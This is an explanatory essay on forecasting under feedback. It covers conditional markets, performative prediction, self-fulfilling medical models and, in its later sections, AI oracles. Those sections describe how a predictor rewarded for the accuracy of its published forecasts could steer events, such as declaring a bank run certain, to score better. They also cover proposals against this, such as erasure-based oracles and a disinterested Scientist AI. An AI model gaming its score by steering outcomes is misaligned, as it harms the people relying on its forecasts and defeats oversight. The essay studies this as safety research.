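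The second check was whether the answers followed two rules. A borrower who defaulted should still default at a higher interest rate, and one who repaid should still repay at a lower interest rate. GPT-3.5 followed the first rule 85.3% of the time and the second 99.6%, and the newer GPT-4o followed both every time in a sample of 10,000 loans. But a program that repeated each loan's real outcome would also score perfectly, even though its answers would imply that interest rates make no difference.

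The predictions also differed on how much a new set of interest rates would reduce defaults. The new rates were only 0.2 percentage points lower on average, although individual rates changed by much more. At the original rates, 12.3% of loans were in default. For the new rates, GPT-3.5 predicted 9.7% and a statistical model of repayment predicted 6.2%. Yang takes GPT-3.5's smaller change as a sign that it corrected the statistical model's mistakes, but we can't know which figure is closer without an experiment. Both language models are also long out of date.

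### If the policy passes, what follows?

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if some event takes place first. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if, say, a recession occurs, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. The market can produce a conditional forecast if traders are refunded unless a stated condition is met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such conditional markets to choose policies, a system he called futarchy.

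The difficulty is that the condition itself can carry information. Suppose a central bank has private data that show trouble ahead in 20% of cases, and it usually responds by cutting interest rates:

| | Trouble ahead (20%) | No trouble (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bank cuts rates | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of recession after a cut | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of recession without a cut | 60% | 10% |

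A rate cut makes a recession less likely in both situations. Yet traders without the bank's data should put the chance of a recession at 36% if the bank cuts rates and 11% if it doesn't, because a cut is a sign of trouble. If the bank always cut rates, the chance would be 14%, and if it never did, 20%. The traders' forecasts are correct, but a bank that chose the option with the lower forecast would never cut rates, which would make a recession more likely.

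*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, describes a similar case in which the same hidden cause affects both an election and the risk of a nuclear attack. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), Dynomight imagines a market that estimates the chance of nuclear war if the United States enforces a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of the no-fly zone itself, but would also infer that a president who ordered one might take other risks.

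Hanson had already listed "decision selection bias" as a problem in his slides on *Conditional Markets*. He argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision is based on information that the prices don't reflect. In the example, if traders could see the bank's data, they would forecast 50% with a cut and 60% without one when there was trouble, and 5% and 10% otherwise, which favours a cut in both cases. Hanson therefore recommends letting insiders trade and, as he repeats in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), announcing decisions just before they are made, so that traders need not worry about what the decision-maker might learn later.

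Dynomight doubts that letting the market make the decision would be enough. Suppose there are markets on two coins, and only the coin with the higher price will be tossed. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. A trader might pay more for B, even though A is more likely to land heads. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay out. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall, A will be tossed instead, and the trader will get a refund.

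The prices are then misleading as probabilities, but the decision may still be good. If traders discover which kind of coin B is, the market will choose B if it always lands heads and A otherwise, which gives an 84% chance of heads overall. If they learn nothing and the market still picks B, the chance of heads falls by only one percentage point. One commenter on Dynomight's essay argued that traders no longer have a reason to overpay for an option when their own bids might cause the market to choose it. Prices would then be unreliable for options the market is unlikely to choose, but the highest-priced option could still be the same. Another reader asked whether conditional and causal probabilities would still differ if the decision-maker promised to follow the market. Dynomight thought they would, and knew of no one who had stated assumptions under which they would be the same.

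Language models can give misleading conditional forecasts for the same reason. If a user writes that the central bank has cut rates and asks what the next year was like, the best prediction depends on the circumstances in which banks usually cut rates, so the 36% figure would be the right answer. The effect of the cut is a separate question, which a model may answer correctly from what economists have written. A user who wants to know the effect can ask for it explicitly, or specify that the bank acted for reasons unrelated to the economy. The model may still use the familiar correlation, as Xun's small models did.

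### When a forecast is enough

Many decisions do not need causal knowledge of this kind. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella with someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The first needs to know only whether it will rain, while the second needs to know whether dancing causes rain. They write the value of changing a decision X₀ as

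dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀)

Here π is the payoff and Y is the outcome, such as rain. The first term is the direct benefit of the decision. It may depend on Y, as the benefit of an umbrella depends on the weather, so working it out requires predicting Y. The second term is the benefit of changing Y, and estimating that takes causal knowledge. An umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so its second term is zero.

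Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement. Patients need months to recover, so the operation does little good for someone who will soon die of something else. The researchers used insurance claims from 98,090 older Americans who had the surgery in 2010. They trained a model on two-thirds of these patients to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery might have caused.

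In that period, 4.2% of the patients died. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% died according to the paper's table and 56% according to its text. The researchers estimated that operating on other eligible patients instead of the riskiest 10% would avoid about 10,500 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year.

Past decisions still matter a little here, because the model learned from people whom surgeons had agreed to operate on. The researchers then used it to estimate the risk for eligible people who had not had surgery, some of whom may have been frail in ways that the claims data do not show. They also had to check whether the riskiest patients had the most to gain from surgery. They found no sign of this in how often patients had seen doctors about their joints or received other joint treatments.

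Doctors in the pneumonia project wanted to know who was at risk, but admission to hospital affects who dies, and past admissions had already affected the data. The project therefore only resembled an umbrella problem, in which a prediction is enough to make the decision. A model that is safe for one purpose can be dangerous for another. Delphi-2M's forecasts could help a health service estimate how many cancer patients it will have in ten years if care stays much the same, but they would be a poor basis for deciding whose treatment to stop.

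### Randomising some decisions

When the decision does affect the outcome, a small amount of randomisation can often supply the information that the records lack. The first hospital could toss a coin for each of 400 of its next 1,000 patients to decide who gets the drug, and let doctors choose for the rest. This would measure the 15-point gain with a standard error of about 5 points. A lender could make small random changes to its interest rates and compare how many borrowers default at each rate. This would test the average effects that GPT-3.5 and the statistical model disagreed about, though it would not show what any particular borrower would have done at a different rate.

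Hanson suggests the same approach for decision markets. A government could roll two dice and, if both show a one, let a coin flip decide whether to change the policy. Prices for bets that count only when the coin decides would be free of selection bias, because the coin flip doesn't depend on the economy. However, traders would get their money back 35 times out of 36, which gives them less reason to do careful research. In a passage quoted by the LessWrong commenter vin, Hanson proposes an alternative in which the government randomly rejects about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have adopted. This gives good estimates of what happens without a proposal, but estimates of what happens with it may still be biased.

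Adjustment can replace an experiment if the records include whatever influenced the earlier decisions. Yang describes one such method for loans, which relates returns to interest rates while holding loan and borrower characteristics fixed. It works only if lenders charged similar borrowers different rates for reasons unrelated to the borrowers' risk.

Neither remedy would have been easy to use for pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care, and if nearly all patients with asthma received intensive care, there would be few who did not to compare them with. Lucas's problem is also hard to solve by experiment. A trial that gave some firms a surprise tax credit would measure their response to a surprise, which may differ from their response to a credit they had learned to expect.

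## Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. If a navigation app predicts that a side road will be the fastest way home from a concert, enough drivers may take it to cause a jam, making the forecast self-defeating. If depositors read that a bank is about to collapse, they may withdraw their money and cause the collapse, making the forecast self-fulfilling. Both are examples of performative prediction, in which publishing or using a forecast changes the outcome.

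In performative prediction, the forecast is one of the causes of the outcome it predicts, so a model that fits the past perfectly may be wrong as soon as someone publishes its output. This differs from the hospital case, where the decisions that misled the managers were already in the records the model learned from.

### Retraining until the forecast comes true

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem a mathematical form. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. They call D the distribution map. In Pearl's terms, D(θ) describes what follows if someone sets the deployed model to θ from outside. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

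PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

Developers rarely know the distribution map. They usually retrain: they collect data while the current model is in use, fit a new model to those data and deploy it in place of the current one.

Suppose a disease would cause 1,000 cases in a season if nobody acted, and officials spend more on prevention when the forecast is higher. If the published forecast is θ, then 1,000 − 0.5θ cases occur. The first model learns from seasons without forecasts, so it predicts 1,000. Officials spend more on prevention, and only 500 people fall ill. After retraining, the model predicts 500. Officials spend less, and there are 750 cases. The next forecasts are 750, 625 and 688, and they settle near 667, where the forecast matches the number of cases that occur.

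Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. It is already the best fit to the data it brings about, so retraining leaves it unchanged. They proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

ε measures how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For squared error in this example, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so each round halves the forecast's distance from 667. If every extra forecast case prevented one real case, the forecasts would alternate between 1,000 and 0 forever.

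Sometimes no forecast can be correct. Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which an event happens if its forecast probability is below one half and doesn't happen otherwise. Traffic jams could follow this pattern if every driver avoided a road whenever an app predicted a jam there. Repeated retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0. The forecast with the lowest loss is one half, but it is also wrong, because the event then doesn't happen.

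The stable forecast of 667 is accurate, but it does not show how many people would fall ill without the officials' response. A new official who saw only mild seasons might cut the prevention budget, and 1,000 people would fall ill. She could not learn this from the stable period's records, because every season shows a forecast of 667 followed by 667 cases. The earlier, inaccurate forecasts were more informative because they were in effect experiments on the officials, which ended when the forecasts started to come true. A forecast of 1,000 led to 500 cases, and a forecast of 500 led to 750. If the response is linear and nothing else changed, those two seasons imply 1,000 cases at a forecast of zero.

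### When an inaccurate forecast has the lower loss

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. In the disease example, the stable forecast is also optimal because it has no error. Stable and optimal forecasts can differ when the outcome is partly random.

When a forecast affects its own outcome, an inaccurate forecast can have a lower average error than an accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their example can be adapted to a music service that displays the chance that a user will like a song. Suppose the true chance is 60%, plus a quarter of the amount by which the displayed figure exceeds 50%. If the service displays 63.3%, the true chance is also 63.3%, so the forecast is stable and accurate. If it displays 70%, the true chance rises only to 65%, so the forecast is five points too high. Yet its average squared error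 is 0.230, compared with 0.232 for the accurate forecast, because the higher figure makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the feedback is weak and the loss is sufficiently curved. A stable model can still predict poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes problems where the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model, and retraining can converge to it.

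*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), explains that an optimal model is usually harder to find than a stable one. Developers can check whether a model is stable using only the data that results from deploying it. To check whether it is optimal, they need to know what data would have resulted from deploying each alternative model, which is an interventional query.

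### Two forecasts that both come true

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, consider a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the actual probability is

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecast is accurate when f(p) = p, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper keeps retraining, its forecasts fall towards 10% from a start of 50% and rise towards 90% from a start of 70%. A forecast of 60% stays there only if it is exact, because after even a small error, retraining moves the forecasts further away.

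Depositors would much prefer the 10% forecast to the 90% one, but it is no more accurate, since both are exactly right and have an average squared error of 0.09. A newspaper that began with a pessimistic model could publish 90% for years and find the forecast right every time it checked. Its recent records would not show that a 10% forecast would also have come true.

### Harmful models that pass accuracy checks

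*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helps most.

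Suppose half of the patients have each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing ones:

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Survival, all patients | 60% | 50% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The model is now better at telling who will survive, because its use has widened the difference between the two groups. In simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 after deployment.

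Someone who watched only the AUC might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that was saving lives. If the hospital had treated nobody, and then started treating the patients a model identified as having fast-growing tumours, survival would rise from 50% to 60% but the AUC would fall from 0.70 to 0.60.

Another common check is calibration, which means that of the patients given a 50% chance of survival, about 50% survive. This check would reveal a change, since only 30% of the patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. But the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model. The retrained model would predict 30%, the hospital would keep withholding treatment, and the model would pass both checks.

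van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, the hospital has either left treatment as it was or changed it only for patients on whom it has no effect. Continued good calibration therefore suggests that the model has made no useful difference. Their proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one.

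They recommend a trial that randomly gives some doctors access to the model and then compares patients' outcomes. Stricter accuracy tests would not replace such a trial. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape outcomes yet make forecasts computationally indistinguishable from what happens, and discusses whether such forecasts are valuable.

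### Feedback mixed with other changes

Many institutions forecast bad outcomes in order to prevent them. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help those students. If the help works, the forecasts look too pessimistic. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts models that predict hospital readmission with models that predict death. A readmission warning may lead to follow-up care that keeps the patient well, while a prediction of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies as predicted.

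A model can also affect which data its successor is trained on. If a bank lends only to people its model approves, the bank's later records contain no repayments or defaults by anyone else. Fybish and Susnjak call this a model feedback loop.

In practice the world also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, therefore split the data at time t into two parts:

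D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) · D(θ) + α_t · P_t

P_t is the part that does not react to the model, and α_t is its share. Retraining converges more easily when this share is large, because the condition for convergence becomes ε < γ / ((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest share at any time. Suppose each extra forecast case prevented 1.2 real ones. The errors would then grow by a factor of 1.2 in every round. If only half of a country's districts responded this way and the rest ignored the forecast, the factor for the national average would be 0.6 and the forecasts would converge.

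If the part of the data that doesn't respond to forecasts keeps changing, retraining can follow slow drift but not rapid, unpredictable changes, because it always fits the previous round's data. Lee and Zrnic prove a bound on the resulting losses that grows with the total distance the stable model moves.

The same formula applies to a language model trained on text that earlier models helped to write. Suppose people use one of two phrasings 60% of the time, and 30% of the new training text comes from a chatbot that always uses the more common one. The share of that phrasing in the new text is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 100% = 72%. A model that learned this text perfectly would predict 72%, as would every later model trained on the same kind of mixture, which overstates how often people use the phrasing on their own. A causal claim that chatbots repeat could gain apparent support in the same way.

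These calculations show the effects feedback can have, but they don't measure how large those effects are in practice. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, for example, but they had to simulate how loan applicants would respond to the model. Their convergence proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the parameters, which is not true of large neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters.

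### Whether accuracy rewards steering

Some researchers have proposed making powerful AI safer by building an oracle, a system that only answers questions or makes forecasts. An oracle whose answers influence events might raise its score more by making the world easier to predict than by describing it correctly.

A scoring rule is proper if honest forecasts earn the best expected score when the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Squared error and the log-loss used to train language models both have this property. Oesterheld and colleagues asked what happens when the forecast does affect the outcome. The bank run gives a vivid answer:

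| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. It is 5.4 percentage points too high, and issuing it almost guarantees a disaster that a forecast of 10% would probably have prevented.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not only squared error, there are cases where only one forecast is accurate but another scores higher. If the way outcomes respond to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In simulations with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual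 probabilities was 0.10.

For events with two outcomes, a scoring rule can be designed so that the best-scoring forecast is arbitrarily close to accurate, provided there is a known limit on how strongly outcomes respond to forecasts. Such a rule must penalise errors at some probabilities far more than errors at others. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, an expert is paid millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half. If several forecasts would each prove accurate once made, either the highest or the lowest scores best. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate forecasts.

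These results apply to a forecaster that maximises its score while taking its own influence into account. Whether training produces such a forecaster depends on what the training holds fixed. In ordinary next-token training, the text already exists, so the model cannot raise its score by influencing it. Retraining on new data also holds the outcomes fixed while it improves the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind lead to accurate forecasts. If more than one forecast would come true, the one that training reaches depends on the starting point, not on the score.

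The incentive returns if developers choose models by the accuracy of their published forecasts. Suppose a newspaper group tries several models, each in a different city, and keeps the one with the lowest error. A model that always declares a bank run certain would beat one that accurately predicts 10%. This could happen even if no model had a goal or knew that its forecasts mattered. Reinforcement learning would favour the same behaviour if it rewarded a model for the accuracy of forecasts people had already read.

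### Forecasts made as if nobody would read them

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose removing the incentive by scoring only the forecasts that nobody sees. Each time the oracle answers, there is a small chance of an "erasure". If one occurs, the system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward:

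reward = I × S(outcome, answer)

S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle scores best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. In the disease example this is 1,000 cases, the figure officials need when deciding whether to act. Chance alone decides which answers stay hidden, so each erasure is also a small randomised experiment on the effect of publishing nothing.

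*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains why this works by drawing two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. Only the second affects the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the first.

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. The network would have had to predict 10.5 for the published prediction to be accurate. Its error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. The design removes the network's incentive to steer events, but its published predictions still affect them.

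Erasing forecasts also has practical limits. When a forecast is erased, people have to let events unfold without it. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, doctors must try the treatment without ever seeing the answer. They cannot put the same question to a second oracle either, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version that erases forecasts only in the system's internal model of the world. This avoids hiding real answers, but the forecast is only as good as that model's account of what would happen if nobody read it.

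Armstrong and O'Rorke also suggest limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers, which makes it hard for the oracle to send a manipulative message. This would not help with the bank, where the single word "yes" might start a run. They acknowledge that such an oracle is least suitable for questions where naming a possibility makes it likely.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators want to train a predictor that never acquires preferences about the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the idea under the name Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed a formal argument for the safety of such a predictor.

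The training data would separate the fact that someone made a claim from the claim itself. "A columnist wrote in May that the bank is unsound" would be recorded as an observation, while "the bank is unsound" would be a hypothesis whose probability the predictor has to estimate. Ordinary next-token training rewards a model for predicting what the columnist would write next, whereas the proposed training would reward the predictor for explaining why the columnist made the claim, and one possible explanation is that the claim is true.

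Training would also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never favours a predictor because of the effects of its forecasts. This rules out both reinforcement learning on real-world results and the newspaper group's method of keeping the model with the best published record. Deployment results could be added to a later training run's data, but only as further observations to explain.

The predictor must still be able to predict the effects of its own forecasts. Bengio and colleagues treat a published forecast as an intervention, so one can ask for the probability of a run if the newspaper published 10%, or 90%. The answers would show which forecasts would come true if published. Because accuracy does not determine which of these to publish, a separate program would choose between them, using rules that people have written and can inspect. It could choose the safer forecast.

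*The Scientist AI*, an earlier overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), suggests a more neutral rule of picking the least committal forecast about the future. In the bank example, this would presumably be 60%, the closest to even odds. Depositors would be far worse off than with 10%, so a rule that ignores consequences can do harm.

Such questions are hard to answer correctly because most of the forecasts in them will never be published. The causal hierarchy theorem also applies here, and past records may not be enough to determine what effect an unpublished forecast would have had. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating these questions accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

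Their main safety result is a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

A predictor counts as dangerous here if using it, even with a safety filter, would raise the odds of some serious harm above a set threshold. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar loss, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards those errors. Both arguments are plausible, but neither R nor C has been measured, and the bound is reassuring only if both numbers are small.

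Critics object that a capable system trained for accuracy could still develop goals of its own, or something that works like them wherever its picture of the world is wrong. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a system would have to make consistent errors about harm, which training penalises. They accept that they have not fully solved the problem of finding out what a network knows but does not express. Their formal definition of consequence-invariance also allows some kinds of steering. The definition is met if training would treat two equally likely futures alike when they are swapped. In their example of a point that drifts left or right, this rules out steering the point towards a target on one side but not towards the centre, because swapping left and right leaves the centre where it is.

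The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, interactions between several predictors, or mistakes caused by too little data. A more practical objection is that companies and their customers want agents, and a predictor trained from scratch may arrive too late to matter. Bengio told Wiblin in an interview that a predictor could soon be useful as a guardrail for the agents companies already build, by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

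A guardrail's forecasts also change what they predict. When the guardrail forecasts serious harm, the system blocks the action, so nobody can tell which forecasts were false alarms, just as a bank can't tell which of the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. Letting a random few of the blocked actions go ahead would show how often the guardrail blocks harmless actions, but this is hardest to justify for the actions that could do the most harm.
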